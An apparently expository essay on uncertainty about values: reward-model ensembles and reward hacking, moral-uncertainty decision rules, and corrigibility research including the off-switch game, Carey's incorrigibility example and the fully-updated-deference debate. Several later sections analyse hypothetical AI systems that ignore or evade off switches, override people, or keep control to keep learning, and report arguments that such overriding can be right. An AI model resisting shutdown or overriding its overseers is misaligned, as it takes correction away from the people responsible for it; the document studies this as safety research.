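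A common precaution is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Developers may use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three approximate one formula or are limits of it:

cautious score = −τ log(average of exp(−r/τ))

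Here r is the score from each model. We can picture an opponent who shifts weight towards the models with the lowest scores but incurs a penalty for doing so, and τ sets the size of the penalty. (Hahami and colleagues write β for τ, which is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann rule.) The formula approaches the average score as τ becomes very large and the lowest score as τ approaches zero.

For example, if eight of ten models rate an answer as good, with a score of 1, and the other two flag it as bad, with a score of −2, the average score is 0.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

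| τ | Cautious score | Average minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | −0.57 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −2.80 |

The last figure is lower than any model's score, so no weighting of the ten models could justify it. The variance rule is exact only if the scores follow a normal curve. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because the finer details of the score distribution are too hard to estimate from so few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. A single model with a Bayesian final layer needs no ensemble, because it directly gives a normal distribution for each score.

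The paper also derives a formula with both minus signs removed, using a Bayesian account in which an answer's appeal grows exponentially with its reward. In this formula, uncertainty raises an answer's score, because a chance of a very high reward counts for more than an equal chance of a very low one. So Bayesian reasoning about rewards does not by itself lead to caution, just as it did not keep the robot off the unfamiliar ground. The paper is purely theoretical, but it cites earlier experiments in which cautious ensembles reduced reward hacking.

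*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes uncertainty after training. A chatbot writes several answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of each answer's estimated uncertainty from its score, then picks the answer with the highest result. The estimate comes from a network trained only on school mathematics problems, and the paper also tests it on harder mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) instead accounts for uncertainty during training and estimates it with ensembles or by prompting language models.

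*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model close to its starting point while it learns from fixed data can increase reward hacking when it later learns from new answers. This can happen when the model produces answers unlike those used to train the reward models. According to the paper, developers usually assume that this early caution makes the later training safer.

A more basic weakness is that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with a standard deviation of one unit. Averaging ten models reduces the standard deviation of the total error from 1.41 to 1.05, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 1.00. The models disagree only because of the individual part, so penalizing disagreement doesn't correct the shared part. If every rater was impressed by long answers, every model will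 overrate them, and disagreement between the models won't reveal the error. Hahami and colleagues mention reports that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the average when an ensemble is small or its models are too similar.

The members of an ensemble can also give similar scores to an answer that divides people, if they all learn the same average. Scoring answers by a low quantile, as in distributional preference learning, penalises such answers, whereas an ensemble penalises answers for which there is little data.

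### Voting and bargaining

Some philosophers treat a person's uncertainty between moral theories as a disagreement to settle. The crudest way to settle it is to follow the most probable theory. This needs no common scale and rules out fanaticism, but the result depends on how we divide up the theories. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the woman wants fruit for her health, a 30% chance that she wants it for the taste and a 40% chance that she wants cake. The most probable value system favours cake, even though there is a 60% chance that she wants fruit. Choosing the option most likely to be best fixes this problem, but both rules ignore how much is at stake.

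Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira choosing her dinner. She gives 40% to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to the view that pigs' welfare also matters but clams' doesn't, 10% to the view that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% to a ban on eating pork. On the most probable view, she should choose pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Only lentil curry avoids a serious wrong on every view. Newberry and Ord expect it to have the highest expected value, though the example doesn't include the numbers needed to calculate this.

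They expect the same verdict from a *moral parliament*, which Bostrom (2009) described as a metaphor that seems roughly right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate and vote. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority a compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the parliament never chooses an option that hardly anyone supports.

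The parliament resists fanaticism because a theory gets no extra delegates for assigning enormous stakes to a choice. But the parliament's verdicts can form a cycle, with fruit chosen over cake, cake over soup and soup over fruit. What imaginary delegates would agree to is also hard to work out, so a programmer could not implement the proposal as it stands.

Bargaining theory is more exact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study the Nash solution, which picks the option a that maximises

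Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is the value of option a under theory i, pᵢ is the theory's probability, and dᵢ is the value it assigns to the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. If we multiply all of one theory's values by ten, the product for every option grows by the same factor, so the choice doesn't depend on the scale each theory uses.

The assistant can order different lunches on different days, and the disagreement point is the worst lunch under each value system. If the value system that prefers fruit has a probability of 60% and the one that prefers cake has 40%, the Nash solution is fruit on three days of a five-day week and cake on the other two. A value system with a probability of 1% would determine one lunch in a hundred, however large the utilities it assigns.

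The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the value systems fail to agree. When the value systems are inside one person, there is no fact about what that outcome would be. If we chose as the disagreement point a sandwich that is as bad as cake by the fruit-loving value system and halfway between fruit and cake by the other, fruit would fall from 60% of days to 30%. Some disagreement points let an improbable value system prevail.

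The bargaining solution also changes when we combine decisions. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One of her two equally probable theories gives most weight to where the money goes, and the other to not killing. If she applies the solution to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and a quarter of the time she both kills someone and gives the money to the cause that is far less important under the first theory. If she applies it to both together, she follows each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight.

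In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find it intuitively attractive to split donations in proportion to one's confidence in each theory, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the Nash solution rates splitting no higher than tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one cause, which few people who like splitting would accept. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred expected value with normalised scales. In the abstract of the published version, they call the choice between that method and the Nash solution an open question.

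### One uncertain person or several who disagree

The rules differ most when a value system is unlikely but the stakes under it are high. Suppose the cafeteria's cake contains gelatine. There is a 90% chance that the woman likes the cake one unit more than fruit, and a 10% chance that she is a strict vegetarian for whom the cake is 100 units worse than fruit. The assistant cannot ask her before it orders.

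| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Fruit, because cake averages −9.1 |
| Expected value after range normalisation | Cake, by 0.9 to 0.1 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Fruit, with a regret of 1 instead of 100 |
| Most probable value system | Cake |
| Moral parliament with nothing else to decide | Cake |
| Nash bargaining from the worst lunch under each value system | Cake on 90% of days |

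I think expected value gives the right answer here, and for the right reason. If the 100 is even roughly correct, a 10% chance of a serious wrong outweighs a slightly nicer lunch. The methods that avoid comparing scales leave out the one fact that matters, which is how much worse the wrong is than a slightly less enjoyable lunch. Bargaining is the strangest of them, because if she is a vegetarian, a fruit lunch every tenth day doesn't make up for the other nine.

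Splitting also leaves her worse off on average when the stakes are equal. If there is a 60% chance that she wants fruit, ordering it all five days gives her an average of 3 right lunches a week, while ordering fruit on three days and cake on two gives her 2.6. Fairness doesn't justify the loss, because only one of the value systems is hers and neglecting the other wrongs nobody. She might still prefer the split if five wrong lunches in a row would be more than five times as bad as one, but an expected value calculation can account for that.

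The same percentages could instead describe ten colleagues who share one order, nine who like the cake and one who is a strict vegetarian. Here the vegetarian certainly exists, and a rule that follows the largest group would fail her every day. Bargaining makes more sense in this case because there is a real disagreement point, since everyone would bring lunch from home without a shared order. If a lunch from home is half a unit worse than fruit for each of them, the Nash solution is fruit every day, because the vegetarian would rather bring her own lunch than accept cake even one day in a hundred.

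When the stakes are equal, splitting is easier to defend for a group than for one person. Suppose three of five colleagues want fruit at lunch and two want cake. Over a five-day week, serving fruit every day gives people what they want at 15 of 25 lunches, while three days of fruit and two of cake does so at 13. But with fruit every day, two people never get what they want. More data about their tastes would not settle whether the two extra lunches are worth that, because it is a question about fairness.

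An assistant that serves a group will usually be unsure about each member's values too. It can average over the value systems each person might have, then use those averages to bargain between people. For a colleague who probably likes cake but may be a vegetarian, the averages would be −9.1 for cake and 0 for fruit. The assistant would still need numbers that are comparable across the value systems one person might have, but not across people.

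## Whether uncertainty about values makes a system ask and defer

The cake with gelatine was a hard case because the assistant could not ask the woman before ordering. When an assistant can ask, asking becomes one more option to evaluate, and an assistant that maximises expected value will sometimes choose it without being separately instructed to. Some researchers hope the same reasoning would make much more capable systems accept correction. Others think the effect would fail just when people needed it.

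### When a question is worth its cost

The *value of information* is how much better the assistant expects to do if it gets the information before deciding. Suppose a right order is worth +1, a wrong one is worth −1, and the assistant gives probability p to the reading of her values it favours. Ordering at once is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If her answer is always right but the interruption subtracts 0.3, asking first is worth 0.7, so the assistant should ask until p reaches 0.85. Her answer is worth 0.8 at p = 0.6, well above the 0.3 lost by interrupting her, but only 0.1 at p = 0.95.

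The threshold rises if the answer stays useful for longer. Before placing a standing order for 250 working days, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure, because one question could prevent 250 wrong lunches. The threshold falls if her answers are unreliable. If she is right 90% of the time, asking about one lunch has a net value of 0.5, and the assistant should stop asking at p = 0.75. If she would say yes whether asked about something healthy or about a treat, the assistant learns nothing from her answer.

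### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this reasoning to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent it, since it usually cannot achieve the goal while it is off. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

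- act at once, which is worth the average of U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off

A rational person lets the robot go ahead only if U is positive. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of either alternative, and is strictly more if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. This result depends on her using the switch according to whether the action is good or bad. If lightning triggered the switch instead, it would stop good and bad actions alike, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to it.

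In the lunch example, suppose the assistant announces an order and the woman can veto it. A veto is worth 0, and she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the order is right or wrong. Waiting for her decision is then worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e. Ordering without waiting is worth 2p − 1, which is less than p − e if 1 − p is greater than e, so the assistant should wait only if it is more likely to be wrong than she is. The last column of the table uses an error rate of 27%, which the Boltzmann rule implies with β = 1 and one unit at stake.

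| Probability that the order is right | Order at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 27% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of a person's utility function U has no reason to override the person if they are rational, but does have a reason if they are not. They argue that overriding is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

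If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average of π′(U)) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. With β = 1 and μ = 1, acting at once is about 0.13 units better than waiting if σ is 1, but about 0.21 units worse if σ is 2.

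A designer could therefore make a robot more likely to wait by making it less certain about values than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this reduced the value the robot produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too certain to accept correction and one too hesitant to be useful.

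Excessive certainty may be the more likely fault in practice, because an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot estimates a person's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if its estimates include uncertainty. Some uncertainty is not always enough, since an assistant that is 90% sure still does better by overriding a person who errs 27% of the time.

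### Machines with the wrong model

All these calculations assume that the machine's probabilities are sound. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and then does what it calculates is best. With a correct model, the second robot never does worse on average, and unless the person is perfectly rational, it does better by disobeying some orders. As it learns more, it increasingly follows orders only when they are the best choice.

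The advantage can become a loss if the model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the assistant scores lunches only on health and taste. Fruit gets 3 for health and 0 for taste, cake gets 0 and 3, and a sandwich gets 1 and 1. She orders the sandwich because she can eat it at her desk. No matter how the assistant weighs health against taste, fruit or cake scores higher, so it treats every sandwich order as a mistake. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Including too many features is safer than including too few, because robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still learned the true preferences in the end.

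In one proposed test for missing features, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A robot that uses the best-fitting reward function should almost always follow a first order, so a low rate suggests that features are missing and that the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with missing features, robots that used this test did better than those that did not.

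*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a different error could get past the test. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. Suppose the assistant's software lists cakes with and without gelatine under one code. It predicts "cake" correctly every time, passes the test, and then keeps ordering the wrong cake.

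Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and can advise the robot. In 10% of cases, however, a programming error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever she says, because both values are higher than the safe action's. It loses 50 units in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 per case, which is more than the person can gain in the rest. Carey then tries several repairs.

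| Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Add an off switch | The faulty robot ignores it, and the average stays negative |
| Force the robot to obey the switch | She can secure an average of 0.9 |
| Also let the robot avoid the place where the switch works | The faulty robot goes around it, and the average is negative again |
| Give the robot a large reward for shutting down | Sound robots shut down too, so she gains nothing |
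| Compensate the robot for whatever it would lose by shutting down | This works if the detour costs the robot a little, and fails if it gains a little |

The theorem about waiting still holds, but it doesn't apply to this robot, whose beliefs about U are wrong and stay wrong. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that people can check, so that shutdown still works if the prior, the reward function or the robot's list of actions contains errors.

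### When each side knows something the other does not

A machine can also have a reason not to wait even when its model is correct and the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows her operating system's version, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

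| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she should approve only when she has the new version, and the average is 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. She then knows that a request for approval means the code is new, and the average rises to 1.75.

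If one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. But an assistant can defer less when the person knows more, as Garber and colleagues show in a variant with three versions of the operating system. The assistant always waits if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, it waits for one kind of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the two sides exchange a limited number of messages can also reduce deference.

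In these examples she gains when the assistant acts alone, so the lack of deference is a problem only if the payoffs leave out something she cares about. Garber and colleagues think the payoffs often would. They also assume that she loses nothing by giving feedback. If each request for approval in the lunch example lowers her payoff by c units, the assistant should wait only if 1 − p is greater than e + c.

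### An assistant that has to work out the goal

Until recently, researchers had tested these ideas only on problems with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player sees the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The player and the assistant both get +1 for each correct change to the blocks and −1 for each incorrect one. Laidlaw and colleagues call such a problem an *assistance game* because the human and the assistant share a goal that only the human knows at the start.

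A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network uses observations of the player to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure then uses these estimates to plan.

When helping a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3% and reduced the player's actions to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others like them.

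This is good evidence that a system uncertain of its goal can use corrections. The experiment did not test whether the system would accept being switched off, and the assistant could not ask questions in words. The assistant had also trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so its pool of possible goals was roughly right. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could give it a reason to stop the player from building.

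For chatbots, they suggest hiding a task from the model, letting it talk to a simulated user, and having another language model judge at the end whether the task is complete. This would reward clarifying questions, whereas training on ratings of single replies discourages them. They have not yet tried the proposal.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that assistance games are primarily a tool for analysis. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to these games would by itself do much to reduce existential risk from AI. He said inference methods were not good enough to track the uncertainty that a very capable system would need to represent, and he recommended investing heavily in better ones.

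### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this into the problem of *fully updated deference*, an argument against relying on uncertainty.

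Suppose the right lunch is worth 1 and any other lunch 0. After a veto, the assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to want fruit or cake, so a guess is worth 0.5. Letting her take over is worth 0.8, because she sometimes chooses badly. Between these two options, the assistant should defer to her. But it could also keep control of the account, watch what she eats for a week and then order, which it expects to be worth 0.95. That is the best option by its own estimates, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason from the start to resist losing control.

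Now suppose she vetoed the order because she is fasting, and none of the value systems the assistant considers includes fasting. A week of observation will improve its beliefs about fruit and cake, but it will never conclude that she wants no lunch. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a system is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of their favourite colour. Once it has asked and learned the colour, it has no reason to listen to anything else they say.

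We cannot solve this by making the system believe that people's behaviour is uninformative. Deferring to people makes sense only if their decisions are evidence of what is right, and a system can learn from that evidence while staying in control. Giving the system evidence that its conclusions will be wrong doesn't help either, because it would revise them and then trust the revised ones.

### What the disagreement is about

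*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that a system can become certain of something terrible only if its designers gave the truth zero probability, and that a system unsure whether people would let it keep observing should ask about that too. He added that a system whose final goal was only 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

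Yudkowsky answered that the system can stop learning before it is certain. Once the loss from gathering more information would exceed the gain, it stops and maximises the average over the value systems it hasn't ruled out. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone can now write down, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

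Ivan Vendrov, who also defends the approach, argues that we should separate errors in the prior from deference. He considers a case where the true value system is in the pool and the system refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people better than they could themselves. Shutting it down would be a mistake by people's own standards unless the system is wrong, which would be an ordinary error that more capable systems should make less often. A critic objected that the prior partly determines what the system counts as an error, so greater capability would not correct a bad prior. Vendrov thinks a prior that includes the true value system is easy to describe in the abstract. But he accepts that building a system that reasons with such a prior could be intractable, and that competition may favour systems that act effectively over systems with accurate beliefs.

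Paul Christiano thinks the argument is sound but limited. Many researchers want systems that accept correction because they do not expect to find a learning procedure that would give the right answer, even with unlimited data. Making a system uncertain about values does not remove the need for such a procedure, because after enough learning the result depends entirely on the procedure. He finds it plausible that imperfect procedures could be good enough for a while, if research on human judgement keeps pace with AI. Vendrov largely agreed.

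Rohin Shah agrees that uncertainty changes a system's behaviour only while there is something left to learn, but he is not much troubled by the argument about deference. In his view, if designers had solved the other problems, including the choice of prior, a system that maximised expected value might prevent people from shutting it down and still do what they want. He doubts that designers can solve those problems.

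The disagreement, then, is about whether the true value system starts with a high enough probability. A probability above zero may not be enough. Suppose the assistant starts with a one-in-a-million probability that she is fasting, and each veto is ten times as likely if she is fasting as if she is not. After one veto the probability is only one in 100,000. It reaches a half after six vetoes and 99% after eight. Learning this slowly is acceptable for choosing lunch, but not for a decision that nobody can reverse. If the prior probability is zero, no number of vetoes will raise it.

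Nobody has shown that a prior over human values meets this standard. Vendrov is right that the underlying problem is a misspecified prior, not deference itself. But people want an off switch mainly to protect against errors they have not found, and an error in the prior can remove the system's reason to let them use the switch.

### Uncertainty that no evidence can remove

It might seem that a system that can never become certain of a person's values would always have a reason to defer to her. The lunch orders are a counterexample, because they can never separate the model with a temptation at the counter from the one with a push towards fruit in the evening. If the assistant considers the two models equally likely, the options are worth the following amounts per lunch:

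| | Average value |
|---|---|
| Standing order for fruit | 0.70 |
| She chooses the evening before | 0.64 |
| She chooses at the counter | 0.51 |
| Standing order for cake | 0.43 |

She picks fruit on 80% of evenings under either model, so her choice gives the assistant no evidence about which model is true. For the assistant, letting her choose in the evening is therefore a lottery with an 80% chance of fruit and a 20% chance of cake. A lottery between two lunches can't be worth more on average than the better of the two, so one of the standing orders is at least as good, whatever probabilities the assistant gives the models.

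Asking her whether to follow her evening orders or her counter orders helps only if the designers assume her answer is evidence of which model is true. If they assume her answer is right 80% of the time, asking raises the average from 0.70 to 0.90. That 80% is a normative assumption. She may also value choosing for herself. If that is worth more than about 0.05 units a lunch to her, the assistant should let her choose in the evening, but it would first have to consider that possibility.

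Designers could instead require deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no agent maximising a single reward can meet a standard set of five criteria for accepting correction in every environment where it could tamper with its reward or shut down. The paper proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so safety always comes before the task. Deference then does not depend on what the system is unsure of, though designers must still specify the safety objectives correctly.

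A rule that the woman's veto always stands would protect her even if the assistant's model left out fasting. It would also make the assistant accept her mistakes. If the assistant is rightly 90% sure of an order and she errs 27% of the time, waiting for her decision leaves her 0.17 units worse off per lunch on average.
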